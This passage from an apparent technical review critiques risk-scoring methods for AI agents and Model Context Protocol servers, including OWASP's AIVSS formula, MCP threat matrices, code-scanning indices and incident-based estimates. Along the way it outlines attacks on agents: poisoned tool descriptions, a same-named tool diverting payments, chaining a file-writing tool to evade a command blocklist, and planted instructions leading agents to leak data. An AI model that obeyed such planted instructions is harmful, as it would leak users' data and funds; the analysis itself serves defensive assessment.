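In the memory-manipulation example, a disgruntled employee plants false material in a database, and the public-relations agent that relies on the database leaks internal company data. The attack is complex and requires high privileges on the internal network. It does high harm to integrity and low harm to confidentiality and availability, and its CVSS score is 5.8.

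Suppose a second company has the same flaw, but its agent can only draft replies, which a person must approve. It has no other tools and no contact with other agents. The first column gives OWASP's ratings, and the second applies the same definitions to the drafting agent:

| Factor | Public-relations agent | Drafting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | 0 |
| Tools | 0.5 | 0 |
| Language | 1 | 0.5 |
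| Context | 1 | 1 |
| Non-determinism | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Opacity | 1 | 1 |
| Persistence | 1 | 1 |
| Identity | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-agent | 0.5 | 0 |
| Self-modification | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 7.5 | 4.0 |

For the public-relations agent:

AARS = (10 − 5.8) × 0.75 × 0.97 = 3.06

AIVSS = (5.8 + 3.06) × 1.00 = 8.86, and so 8.9

For the drafting agent:

AARS = (10 − 5.8) × 0.40 × 0.97 = 1.63

AIVSS = (5.8 + 1.63) × 1.00 = 7.43, and so 7.4

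Both scores fall in the "high" band. OWASP advises treating scores within a band as equivalent, so the two flaws would get the same priority even though one agent publishes by itself and the other can't publish. The assessor could also count the human approval as a strong mitigation, which would lower the drafting agent's score to 5.0. But the approval has already lowered the autonomy rating, so this would count it twice.

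A small change in an input can also move a score into a different severity band. If attackers started exploiting the first company's flaw, the threat multiplier would rise from 0.97 to 1.00 and the score from 8.86 to 8.95, which rounds to 9.0 and is rated "critical". The rating of 1 for self-modification is doubtful. OWASP justifies it by saying that the agent modifies its own context when it retrieves material, but its definition reserves a 1 for agents that can change their tools or control flow, or write and run code. The employee, not the agent, changed the database. With a rating of 0, the score would be 8.4.

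### How much the flaw itself matters

Before mitigation, the equation is a weighted average of the CVSS score and 10:

CVSS + AARS = (1 − w) × CVSS + w × 10, where w = (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

For the public-relations agent, w is 0.73, so a one-point difference in CVSS changes the result by only 0.27. Even a trivial flaw in this agent scores at least 7.3 at the default settings. Seven of the ten examples have a factor sum of 7.5 or more, so the same applies to them.

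The equation has no exception for harmless flaws. The goal-manipulation example goes from a CVSS score of 2.1 to an AIVSS score of 7.1. If a repair removed all of the harm and the CVSS score fell to zero, the equation would still give

0 + 10 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 6.3

An assessor would presumably delete the entry at that point, but a partial repair would barely change the score. In such cases, OWASP advises owners to limit the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of focusing on the patch. This is sensible if similar flaws are likely to follow, but it doesn't fit the example well because the assistant has no relevant tools and the harm is inaccurate answers.

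Amplification hardly changes the order of OWASP's own ten examples, although OWASP states that it can significantly reshuffle findings. Cascading failures and identity impersonation swap places, and tool misuse and orchestration are no longer tied. Amplification mainly narrows the range of scores, from 2.1–9.4 under CVSS to 7.1–10.0 under AIVSS. CVSS rates three of the examples critical, while AIVSS rates seven critical and three high.

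The mitigation factor has a larger effect than any of the ten agent factors. Strong mitigation cuts every score by a third, so no flaw can score above 6.7, and all ten examples become "medium". With partial mitigation, no flaw can be rated "critical". OWASP reserves "strong" for validated defences that hold up under real operating conditions. The adaptive attacks described earlier suggest that few defences against prompt injection would qualify, but an optimistic assessor could still choose that rating.

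### From a product to an average to an uplift

The early draft had a different equation. Huang, in *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System AIVSS*, added three components and then adjusted the total:

AIVSS = (0.3 × base + 0.5 × AI-specific + 0.2 × impact) × temporal metrics × mitigation multiplier

The AI-specific component was the product of nine metrics, each from 0 to 1, and a multiplier of up to 1.5 for complex models. The nine were:

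- model robustness
- data sensitivity
- ethical implications
- decision criticality
- adaptability
- adversarial attack surface
- lifecycle vulnerabilities
- governance and validation
- threats specific to language models in the cloud

A higher value meant a more severe problem. Suppose all nine are at 0.9, and then the owner improves governance until that metric falls to 0.05:

0.9⁹ = 0.39

0.9⁸ × 0.05 = 0.02

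The AI-specific component falls by 94%, although the model is just as easy to fool and its data just as sensitive. A zero on any one metric would reduce the component to zero. Multiplication makes sense when an attacker must complete every step, as in the attack graph for the training pipeline, but these nine metrics mostly measure separate problems.

The draft's scores also stayed near the bottom of its scale. The base component multiplied the CVSS weights without the constant 8.22 that scales up their product, and no combination of answers could produce a final score above 2. Since "low" ran from 0.1 to 3.9, no vulnerability could be rated medium or higher. The worked example gave a complex model with weak defences and sensitive data a score of 0.323, but the listed inputs give about 0.23.

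Version 0.5, which TrustThink's *AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* (2025) dates to 30 July 2025, replaced the product with an average:

AIVSS = [(CVSS base score + factor sum) ÷ 2] × threat multiplier

It had the same ten factors as version 0.8, except that it rated goal-driven planning where the later version rates language. OWASP chose the average to give the flaw and the agent equal weight. The drawback is clearest in the supply-chain example, where a malicious library takes over the host computer as soon as the agent starts. The CVSS score was 9.3 and the factor sum only 1.0:

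AIVSS = [(9.3 + 1.0) ÷ 2] × 0.97 = 5.0

OWASP's scoring system lowered the flaw's rating from critical to medium. Anticipating objections, OWASP argued that the low factor sum "correctly moderates" the CVSS score because the agent's abilities don't significantly amplify this kind of attack. But an attacker who controls the computer has complete control whether or not the agent is autonomous. The agent's lack of special abilities is therefore a reason not to raise the score, but it doesn't justify lowering it.

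Version 0.8 corrects this by making the CVSS score the minimum before the mitigation factor is applied. The supply-chain example now scores 9.7. Most of the increase comes from the new equation, which would give 9.4 even with the old factor sum of 1.0.

| Core risk | CVSS | Version 0.5 | Version 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
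| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| Orchestration | 9.4 (8.3 in version 0.5) | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 6.3 | 9.3 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 5.7 | 8.9 |
| Critical systems | 6.9 | 5.8 | 9.2 |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 5.0 | 9.7 |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 4.8 | 8.3 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 3.0 | 7.1 |

Version 0.5 gave eight of the ten examples a lower score than CVSS did, even though the system was meant to show that CVSS understates the danger of agents. Seven of the examples also have scores that are too high, because the printed factor sum is more than the ratings beside it add up to. For tool misuse, the ratings add up to 7.0, not the printed 8.5, so the score should have been 8.0.

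### Where the numbers come from

The system's numbers are expert judgements. The early draft suggested weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 for its three components, but one of the two calculator programs that came with it used 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the other used 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30. In version 0.5, the team discussed each scenario and agreed on the ratings. In version 0.8, OWASP describes the lowest mitigation factor, 0.67, as a "provisional anchor" set by consensus, and plans to adjust it when organisations report how well their defences work. The value for theoretical flaws has also fallen from a suggested 0.91 in version 0.5 to 0.50.

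The equation gives all ten factors equal weight. Version 0.8 includes a table of the factors that matter most for each risk (for tool misuse, for example, autonomy, tools and language), but the equation doesn't use it. Bitton and colleagues at least derived their weights from structured comparisons and measured how far their experts agreed.

OWASP reports no test of whether different assessors give the same ratings or whether high scores predict attacks. Comparing the system's two versions is a rough substitute for the first test, because both rate the same ten risks on nine shared factors. Between July 2025 and March 2026, 40 of those 90 ratings changed, 37 of them upward. Some changes are justified, because definitions became stricter or looser and the orchestration scenario changed. Others are hard to explain. For example, the water-treatment agent's rating for multi-agent interaction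 rose from 0 to 1 because it coordinates with "downstream physical infrastructure systems", which are not agents.

The examples also differ over what the assessor should rate. The definitions describe the agent, but many of the ratings describe the attack. In the supply-chain example, language is rated 0 because the malicious code doesn't depend on it, regardless of what the agent can do. In the impersonation example, opacity is rated 1 because the attacker designed the deception to go unnoticed. Two careful assessors could differ by several points on the factor sum if one followed the definitions and the other followed the examples.

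The closest thing to outside evidence for the scores is a December 2025 survey in which project contributors ranked the ten risks by severity. They put access control violation first, closely followed by insecure interaction with critical systems and goal manipulation. But goal manipulation has the lowest AIVSS score of the ten, and cascading failures, which score 9.4, ranked near the bottom of the survey. The survey therefore gives the scores little support, although the comparison is inexact because the contributors ranked whole categories and each score applies to a single scenario.

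OWASP takes the survey as support for its approach, partly because the average rankings spanned only 31% of the possible range. It infers from this that the risks are tightly connected. But averages also end up close together when respondents disagree with one another, so interpreting the figure would require a measure of how much they agreed.

### From scores to priorities

In version 0.8 of AIVSS, OWASP discourages teams from using the decimals to decide which critical findings to fix first, since it regards 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent. It plans to add a decision tree based on SSVC, the method that CISA applies to CVE records. Teams would use the tree to decide what to fix and when, based on the AIVSS severity band and facts about their organisation.

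The tree is in a separate draft that is open to contributions, and version 0.8 doesn't list the tree's questions or outcomes. A question about public safety, for example, could put the water-treatment agent ahead of the deepfake case, although both are critical and their scores differ by only 0.1. How well the tree separates cases would depend on its questions, since the SSVC tree for suppliers gave most of the 56 attacks on language models the same top priority.

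For now, OWASP recommends that a committee classify each agent as high, moderate or low risk before release, using the scores and its own judgement. A higher class means more testing and possibly approval by senior managers. OWASP sets no fixed thresholds, so two companies could classify agents with identical scores differently.

### AIUC-1 and use in practice

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) published version 0.8 of AIVSS jointly with OWASP. A companion document, called a crosswalk, maps AIVSS to AIUC-1, the company's standard for AI agents. A team that has scored a risk can use it to find the related parts of the standard, and an auditor can use it to see which risks a requirement addresses.

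This makes AIVSS easier to use in audits, but it isn't evidence that anyone uses the scores to set insurance terms. OWASP mentions organisations that have used the system over several rounds of assessment, but doesn't name them or give their results. Huang's *Decoding the Future of AI Security* credits more than 100 experts with helping to develop version 0.5. Their involvement shows interest in the project but not use of the scores.

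An insurer couldn't set a premium from an AIVSS score alone, because a premium depends on how often losses will occur and how much they will cost. AIVSS doesn't estimate how often attacks occur, and OWASP warns that an increase from 5.0 to 6.0 doesn't represent the same difference in financial loss as an increase from 9.0 to 10.0. The ten factor ratings may be more useful to an underwriter than the final score, because they record whether an agent can act without approval and what it can reach.

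## Rating the Model Context Protocol in words and by code scanning

Many AI agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as one for searching a mailbox and one for sending a message. The server gives each tool a name, a plain-language description and a list of the inputs it needs. The application that runs the agent passes the descriptions to the language model. The model chooses a tool and fills in the inputs, and the server runs the tool and returns the result.

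An attacker can exploit a flaw in an MCP server's code or plant instructions in the tool descriptions and results that the model reads. Either way, the tool often has access to the user's passwords and files. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) counted 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026 and found that the registry does little to vet them.

Of three MCP ratings published in 2026, one assesses the protocol's rules in words, one scans the code of servers, and one applies a formula to types of threat.

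### Four protocols rated high, medium or low

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compared MCP with three protocols for communication between agents: Google's Agent2Agent (A2A), Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP). It followed SP 800-30, NIST's guide to risk assessment, in which the assessor identifies threats and vulnerabilities, then judges likelihood, impact and risk. It rated twelve vulnerabilities, four each for setup, operation and updates. Each is a security control that a protocol lacks or doesn't enforce.

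Likelihood depends on how well the protocol's design prevents an attack and how open a typical deployment is. In shortened form, the criteria are:

| Level | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| High (3) | No effective control; attackers can strike remotely through open interfaces | Large data leak, unauthorised actions or a system-wide failure |
| Medium (2) | Partial controls, or an attack that needs a user's help or some privileges | Limited leak, or disruption that one organisation can recover from |
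| Low (1) | Strong access control and isolation; little outside access | Negligible harm that is quickly reversed |

The risk is then

Risk = likelihood × impact

A result of 1 or 2 is low, 3 or 4 is medium, and 6 or 9 is high.

One of the twelve vulnerabilities is that MCP doesn't require a check on where a tool comes from. Suppose a bank's assistant is connected to two servers that each offer a payment tool with the same name. One server belongs to an approved payment company and the other to an attacker. MCP doesn't cryptographically tie a tool's name to its provider, so the application has to choose by name, description or order. Anbiaee and colleagues rate the likelihood high because MCP doesn't require signed code, and the impact high because a malicious tool would run inside a trusted system. The risk is 3 × 3 = 9, which is rated high.

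They also tested this vulnerability on a small system of their own, with 100 payments in each setup. The main results were:

| How the application chooses | Situation | Payments sent to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| First tool on the list | Approved tool listed first | 0 |
| First tool on the list | Attacker's tool listed first | 100 |
| Best match to the request | Approved tool has the more trustworthy description | 0 |
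| Best match to the request | Attacker's tool has the more trustworthy description | 100 |
| Best match, with ties broken at random | Identical descriptions | 52 |

The test confirms that an attacker can receive the payment without breaking into anything. But the results of 0 and 100 follow from the selection rule, so repeating the trial adds no information, and 52 is about what a coin toss would give. The test doesn't show how many real applications choose tools this way, or how often an attacker could get a server onto the list. It therefore supports the claim that MCP lacks the control, but not an estimate of the likelihood.

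The first version of the paper gives these ratings for the twelve vulnerabilities:

| Protocol | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Agora | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| ANP | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| A2A | 1 | 11 | 0 |

MCP's two medium ratings are for weak governance of new components and missing limits on the number of requests. A2A does better mainly because it uses established login standards, which help confine an attack to one agent. However, MCP connects agents to tools, while the other three connect agents to each other. Anbiaee and colleagues acknowledge that their payment test would not apply directly to the others, so MCP's lower standing partly reflects its different purpose.

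At least one difference between the ratings is poorly supported. For software components that change without coordination, the first version explains likelihood in the same words for MCP and A2A but rates MCP high and A2A medium. The current version gives A2A its own explanation, that compatible messages limit the damage.

The ratings also describe typical use of a protocol, so they don't change with the deployment. If an owner connects an agent to a single server written in-house and blocks all others, no rival payment tool can appear, so the owner could lower the likelihood to 1 and the risk to 1 × 3 = 3, or medium.

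### The faults of risk matrices, and their use

The grid that combines the two levels is a risk matrix, which many industries use. In 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps fewer than one in ten.

One reason is that very different risks can share a cell. Suppose "high" likelihood means a chance of at least two thirds in a year and "high" impact means a loss of at least $1 million. A 70% chance of losing $1 million has an expected cost of $0.7 million, while a 90% chance of losing $50 million has an expected cost of $45 million. The second is more than sixty times as large, but both score 9. Nine of MCP's twelve vulnerabilities are in this top cell, so the matrix can't help an owner decide which of those nine to fix first.

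A matrix can also rank two risks the wrong way round. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 and each level covers a third of the range:

| | Likelihood | Impact | Actual product | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent nuisance | 0.90 (high) | 0.10 (low) | 0.09 | 3 × 1 = 3, medium |
| Rarer, more harmful attack | 0.30 (low) | 0.65 (medium) | 0.20 | 1 × 2 = 2, low |

The attack with twice the risk gets the lower rating. Such errors are most common when likelihood falls as impact rises. In that case, a random ranking can be better than the matrix, according to the account of Cox's work on the blog Eight to Late (2009). The blog adds that this pattern is quite common, since many situations combine frequent small harms with rare large ones.

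The comparison of agent protocols has the opposite pattern, with likelihood and impact at the same level in 41 of the 48 ratings. Reversals are therefore less of a worry, but the likelihood ratings add little information because a reader could predict most of them from the impact ratings. The assessors may not have judged the two entirely separately.

JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, also lists centering bias, the tendency of assessors to avoid the ends of a scale. Likelihood and impact are both medium in 23 of the 48 ratings, including 11 of A2A's 12. This could be centering bias, or it could be because A2A has partial controls almost everywhere.

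The best argument for a matrix is that the alternatives need data nobody has. Anbiaee and colleagues used no incident records because the protocols are new and have had few public deployments. A figure such as "a 37% chance per year" would have been a guess that looked like a measurement. A matrix is also quick to fill in and gives a group something specific to discuss.

The matrix's value depends on the reasons behind its ratings. Anbiaee and colleagues print a reason for each one, so readers can spot problems such as the duplicated explanation for A2A. The matrix separates MCP's unsigned updates, which are high on both scales, from name collisions in ANP, which are low on both because the protocol gives every agent a unique identifier. It isn't precise enough to rank the vulnerabilities rated "high" against each other.

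### From a weakness in the code to a risk index

In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) ran static analysis on open-source MCP servers, which searches source code for known patterns of error without running it. They used CodeQL and Joern, and also ran a Cisco scanner on some of the servers. They had a language model draft 54 searches for Joern and tested them for correct syntax and stable behaviour.

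They assign each finding to a CWE weakness and link it to CAPEC, MITRE's catalogue of attack patterns for ordinary software. They then use five values from the two catalogues:

- LA, the likelihood of attack in CAPEC, from 1 to 3
- LE, the likelihood of exploit in CWE, from 1 to 3
- MI, the number of development phases in which programmers can introduce the weakness
- TS, the typical severity in CAPEC, from 1 to 5
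- CC, the number of consequences that CWE lists

The risk index multiplies all five:

Risk index = (LA × LE × MI) × (TS × CC)

One weakness lets users reach someone else's records by changing an identifier in a request. Its values are LA = 3, LE = 3, MI = 1, TS = 5 and CC = 3:

(3 × 3 × 1) × (5 × 3) = 135

The published indices have a maximum of 100, so the researchers must have rescaled the products, although the paper doesn't explain how. SQL injection scores 83.3, missing authorization 33.3 and exposure of sensitive information 16.7.

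Some of the inputs are poor measures of risk. The number of development phases in which programmers can make a mistake has little to do with how easily an attacker can exploit it. The number of consequences depends partly on how thoroughly MITRE wrote the entry. The likelihood of exploit is missing from 76.4% of the CWE entries, and the method substitutes the likelihood of attack from CAPEC. For those entries, the formula squares the CAPEC rating, so "high" counts 2.25 times as much as "medium" (9 against 4) instead of 1.5 times.

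### What the scan found

The sample contained 222 servers written in Python, each with more than 100 stars on GitHub, the code-sharing site. The scan found at least one weakness in 191 of them, or 86%, and 15,962 findings in total. Five weaknesses accounted for about three quarters of the findings:

| Weakness | Share of findings |
|---|---|
| Missing authorization | 30.4% |
| Exposure of sensitive information | 15.9% |
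| Missing authentication | 15.3% |
| Improper authentication | 7.4% |
| SQL injection | 6.7% |

Kumar and colleagues report no error rate for the scan, so it's unclear how many of the 15,962 findings are real. Kraishan's census did estimate one for its own scanner, which searched for simpler text patterns and reported problems in 15.2% of 14,353 servers. Kraishan checked 294 of the findings by hand and judged 56% correct. The share was 93% for unpinned dependencies (outside software without a fixed version) but only 17% for command injection. Correcting for the false findings lowered the estimated share of servers with command injection from 1.06% to 0.18%.

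These error rates don't apply directly to *MCP-in-SoS*, because CodeQL and Joern can follow data through a program. But if the tools make similar errors on SQL injection, many of the errors would affect a weakness with one of the highest indices. The gap between 15% and 86% has several possible causes, including the choice of servers, the tools and the definition of a weakness. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how many servers an attacker could exploit.

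*VIPER-MCP* (2026) scans code and checks the findings in a running program, which produces better evidence than scanning alone. In a test on 260 servers, it missed 10 of the 130 vulnerable ones and raised no false alarms on the other 130, which had no known flaws of the kind it looks for.

### How a total based on counts treats large repositories

*MCP-in-SoS* combines the findings in one repository, the collection of files that makes up a server, in two steps. It first calculates their severity as a root mean square. It squares each finding's index, averages the squares and takes the square root, which gives extra weight to the worst findings. It then multiplies by the logarithm of the number of findings, N:

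Score = severity × log₁₀(N + 1)

These invented repositories show how the formula behaves with the published indices and two round numbers:

| Findings | N | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weakness with an index of 100 | 1 | 100 | 30.1 |
| Nine SQL injections | 9 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| 999 weaknesses with an index of 30 | 999 | 30 | 90.0 |

The large repository ranks first, although each of its weaknesses is far milder. The logarithm limits the effect of size. Under a plain sum of the indices, which the paper also calculates, the large repository would score 40 times as much as the one with nine SQL injections. But if two servers have equally careful programmers, the one with more code will tend to have more findings and a higher score. Kraishan found the same tendency in the census, where servers with about 2.7 times as many files had nearly twice the odds of a high-severity finding.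 A single serious flaw can never score more than 30.1, even if it is all an attacker needs.

The formula can also penalise repairs. Suppose a repository has 10 SQL injections and 90 exposures of sensitive information:

Before repairs: 30.7 × log₁₀(101) = 61.6

After fixing all 90 exposures: 83.3 × log₁₀(11) = 86.7

The repairs remove the milder findings, so the average severity rises, and this raises the score more than the smaller count lowers it. As a result, the score is 41% higher even though the server is safer. A plain sum would have fallen, because every repair removes something from it.

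Kumar and colleagues then take the logarithm of each score and rescale the results so that the lowest-scoring repository in the sample gets 0 and the highest gets 100. Bands of 20 points run from "Very Low" to "Very High". Of the 191 repositories with findings, 47.6% are "High" and 18.3% are "Very High".

These percentages depend partly on one repository. It is the only one rated "Very Low" (0.5% of the sample), so it sets the bottom of the scale, and every other repository scores at least 20. Without it, the next-lowest repository would score 0 and the other scores would fall. The threshold for "High" would then rise from 60 to at least 68 points on the present scale, without any change to the repositories' code.

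### MCPThreatHive's multipliers and cap

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCPThreatHive*, present a platform that collects reports of MCP threats from security websites, research papers and vulnerability databases. A language model sorts the reports into 38 types of threat. The platform's default formula, adapted from DREAD, is a weighted sum of four factors:

R = 0.35 × L/7 + 0.30 × S + 0.20 × I + 0.15 × D

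L is the severity of the impact on a seven-level scale, and S is the attack's success rate. I is 0.5 if the effects are brief, 0.75 if they last for a session and 1 if they last longer. D is 0.33 if only insiders can carry out the attack, 0.66 if it is moderately easy and 1 if it is trivial.

Multipliers then raise the score for three features of agent attacks. The multiplier is 1.20 if the attack works by influencing the model's reasoning, 1.15 if it chains several tools, and 1.10 if it is hard to observe while it happens. The final score has a ceiling of 10:

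Score = the smaller of 10 and 10 × R × P

where P is the multiplier. A score of at least 9 is critical. The paper gives no rule for attacks with several of these features, but the natural reading is to multiply the values together.

In the paper's own example, direct prompt injection has L = 6, S = 0.85, I = 0.75 and D = 1:

R = 0.300 + 0.255 + 0.150 + 0.150 = 0.855

10 × 0.855 × 1.20 = 10.26, and so 10.0

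This attack reaches the ceiling with only one multiplier. If all three apply:

P = 1.20 × 1.15 × 1.10 = 1.518

10 × R × 1.518 = 10 when R = 0.659

Every base score above about 0.66 therefore becomes 10.0. Two invented attacks with all three features show what gets lost:

| | L | S | I | D | R | Without the ceiling | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately easy attack, lasts a session | 5 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.679 | 10.3 | 10.0 |
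| Trivial attack, lasts longer | 7 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0.985 | 15.0 | 10.0 |

The second attack does more harm, works more often, lasts longer and is easier to carry out, but both attacks get the same final score, so a team can't use the scores to decide which to deal with first. The multipliers are meant to draw attention to the attacks most specific to agents, but the formula is most likely to leave those same attacks tied.

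Dividing the scores by 1.518, the largest possible multiplier, would preserve their order, but Shen and colleagues would then have to move the thresholds for "critical" and the other bands. AIVSS avoids the problem differently, by adding only a fraction of the gap between the original score and 10.

Because the factors are added, as in the CVSS base score, the result can stay high even when an attack is very unlikely to work. If an owner's application resists every direct prompt injection, S is zero, but the other three factors still add up to 0.60, so the score is 10 × 0.60 × 1.20 = 7.2, which is rated high.

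Shen and colleagues tested the platform on one known incident from 2025, in which hidden instructions in a public GitHub repository led an agent to take data from a private one. The platform correctly classified the incident as indirect prompt injection and data theft. This tested only how the platform classifies threats, not how it scores them, and the researchers acknowledge that they need many more incidents to measure accuracy.

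### Flaws in the server and the behaviour of the model

The mail agent described earlier could reach its mailbox through an MCP server with no coding errors, and *MCP-in-SoS* would find nothing wrong with that server. But if a message contained an instruction to forward a password-reset link, the model might still call the search tool and then the sending tool, and both would work as their programmer intended.

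*MCP-in-SoS* excludes the effect of prompt injection on the model. The closest weakness it reports, in which a server uses its own privileges on an attacker's behalf, has an index of only 5.0 out of 100. Kumar and colleagues warn that this index may understate the danger, which depends heavily on what the server can reach.

Some attacks depend on combinations of tools. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands. The command tool blocks dangerous commands, such as file deletion, but doesn't check the contents of files it runs. An attacker can use the first tool to write a script containing the blocked command and the second to run the script. Neither tool's code calls the other, because the model or the user chooses the order, so a scanner that follows calls through the source code finds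 no connection between them.

Zha and colleagues built a scanner that looks for such combinations within a server. It produced 27,123 reports on 10,121 servers, and 8,422 of the reports involved chains of tools. They tried to reproduce 150 reports in an isolated environment and succeeded with 124, including 19 of the 20 chains. The last tool did not cause the harm by itself in any of the 19. A count of separate weaknesses could miss all of these attacks, though the sample of chains is small.

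The risk also depends on the application and its model. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) tested tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. Success rates ranged from 0% in Claude Desktop to 100% in Cursor, a coding application. The adaptive attacks described earlier are a reason not to treat the 0% as permanent. Still, the same server can be far more dangerous with one application than with another, and neither rating the protocol nor scanning the server would show this difference.

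| Rating | What it examines | Flaws in a server's code | The model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anbiaee and colleagues | The protocol's rules | Not examined | Considered in general, such as how applications choose tools |
| Kumar and colleagues | The code of each server | Main subject | Excluded |
| Shen and colleagues | Types of threat | Only as types of threat | Included through the success rate and a multiplier |

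Threats to the model can be rated high and still be rare. Kraishan's scanner found no overt tool poisoning in the 14,353 servers, although it could have missed disguised instructions. Network access without proper protection, such as a server that accepts connections without a login, was much more common, affecting about 6.8% of servers after correction for false alarms. An owner choosing among public servers is therefore more likely to meet a configuration mistake than an openly poisoned tool. But the census covers only what servers publish, so it would not capture the malicious instruction to the mail agent, which would arrive in an email.

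A scan can also go out of date quickly. Kraishan found that 51% of the 8,900 servers with more than one version had changed their description, software packages or network address between versions. In 370 cases, the server moved to a different host but kept its name, and MCP did not notify applications that already used the server. The registry doesn't record versions of tool definitions, so changes to the tools are harder to detect. *Exposed by Design* (2026), which tested servers on the open internet, reports 41.6% turnover in three days.

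The owner of the mail agent could scan the server's code, pin its version and address, and repeat the scan before accepting a change. To learn how the model behaves, the owner would also have to send test emails with planted instructions to the agent, running with its usual application, model and tools.

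## Estimates built from recorded incidents

Test emails can't tell the owner of the mail agent how often anyone will send a malicious one. The attack graph, FRAME and OWASP's score for agents don't estimate this either. A likelihood needs a base rate, which is how often something happens in a known population:

Base rate = incidents ÷ (systems exposed × years observed)

If attackers hijacked 6 of 1,000 similar agents over two years, the base rate would be 6 ÷ 2,000 agent-years, or 0.3% per agent per year. For flaws with CVE numbers, EPSS and CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities provide part of the evidence for such a rate. For other attacks, researchers have used incident databases such as the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, mostly from the news, about AI systems that failed or caused harm.

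### CORTEX and its likelihood score

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, built a risk score from more than 1,200 incidents, mainly from this database. They sorted the incidents into 29 groups, such as prompt injection, leaks of personal data and discriminatory outcomes. Each group has a likelihood L from 0 to 5, based on how its number of incidents ranks among the groups, and an impact I from 1 to 5. A curve turns the two into a number between 0 and 1:

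U = 1 − e^(−3 × (L ÷ 5) × (I ÷ 5))

The printed formula leaves out the divisions by 5, but the published results require them. The final score is a weighted sum of U and five ratings of the deployment:

Score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

| Rating | What it measures | Value for a public chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| C | Sensitivity of the setting and the people affected | 0.70 |
| G | Level of regulation and oversight | 0.75 |
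| T | Technical exposure | 0.60 |
| E | Public reach | 0.70 |
| R | Risk left after defences | 0.60 |

Prompt injection has a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 4:

U = 1 − e^(−3 × 1 × 0.8) = 0.909

Score = 0.35 × 0.909 + 0.4375 = 0.756

This is a high risk on the paper's scale, where "high" starts at 0.70 and "critical" at 0.85.

The incidents affect only the first term. The five ratings add 0.4375 to every group, so all 29 scores fall between 0.438 and 0.770. A type of incident with a likelihood of zero still scores 0.438. With the default ratings for a diagnostic assistant in healthcare, the same type would score 0.56, a moderate risk. The oversight rating is higher for organisations with externally audited processes, so better governance can raise the risk score.

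The likelihoods correspond only loosely to the incident counts. One group has two recorded incidents and another has three, yet both have a likelihood of zero. Model extraction, with 12 incidents, has a likelihood of 2, while two other groups with 12 incidents each have a likelihood of 1.

Even a careful ranking would not give a base rate. If every count rose tenfold, the ranks would stay the same, and so would the likelihoods based on them. CORTEX lists 42 incidents of prompt injection but doesn't estimate how many systems were exposed to it. That number matters because 42 incidents would be alarming among 1,000 systems but negligible among ten million.

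Muhammad and colleagues tested the scores only by simulation. They varied the likelihood and impact of ten groups by up to 10%, varied the other ratings slightly, and recalculated each score 1,000 times. For prompt injection, half the results were below 0.755 and 90% were below 0.771. The range is narrow because they assumed little variation, so it doesn't show that the scores are accurate.

In discussing the simulation, they also report that lowering R from 0.60 to 0.55 raised one group's score by 0.02 to 0.03, but under the formula the score should fall by 0.0075 (0.15 × 0.05). A more useful test would be to set the likelihoods from incidents up to a certain date and check whether they predicted later incidents.

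### How many of the incidents were attacks

CORTEX doesn't separate attacks from accidents, but the paper gives the number of incidents in each group, which allows a rough split. The numbers add up to only 624, about half of the incidents that the team reports sorting. Six groups are named after attacks on AI systems:

| Group | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection and manipulation | 42 |
| Training data poisoning | 31 |
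| Adversarial inputs (evasion) | 17 |
| Supply chain and tampered models | 15 |
| Membership inference and related attacks | 14 |
| Model extraction | 12 |
| Total | 131 |

These groups contain 21% of the 624 incidents. The two largest groups, toxic or misleading outputs (66) and discriminatory outcomes (57), don't require an attacker. Deepfake abuse (25) is deliberate, but the attacker uses the AI as a tool to target someone else. An owner who treated all the incidents as evidence of attacks would greatly overestimate the number of attacks.

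Two other studies found far fewer attacks in the same database. Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, combined cases from ATLAS, the AI Incident Database and research papers. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, extended the work in December 2025. Both teams searched the incident database for the word "attack" and then checked which results involved a tactic or technique from ATLAS or ATT&CK:

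| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases from ATLAS | 15 | 26 |
| Search results from the incident database | 60 | 254 |
| Results that matched a listed tactic or technique | 13 | 18 |
| Unique incidents among those | 8 | 12 |
| Entries from research papers | 14 | 55 |
| Published total | 89 | 93 |

The two totals count different things. The 2022 total includes all 60 search results, 47 of which matched nothing in the catalogues. The 2025 total includes only the 12 unique incidents, and its 55 entries from the literature are distinct techniques and tactics that a language model extracted from 300 papers. If the 2022 study had counted only unique incidents, its total would have been 37.

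A search for one word will miss some attacks, and CORTEX also drew on other sources, but the gap between 12 incidents and 131 is large enough to suggest that the teams had very different ideas of what counts as an attack on an AI system.

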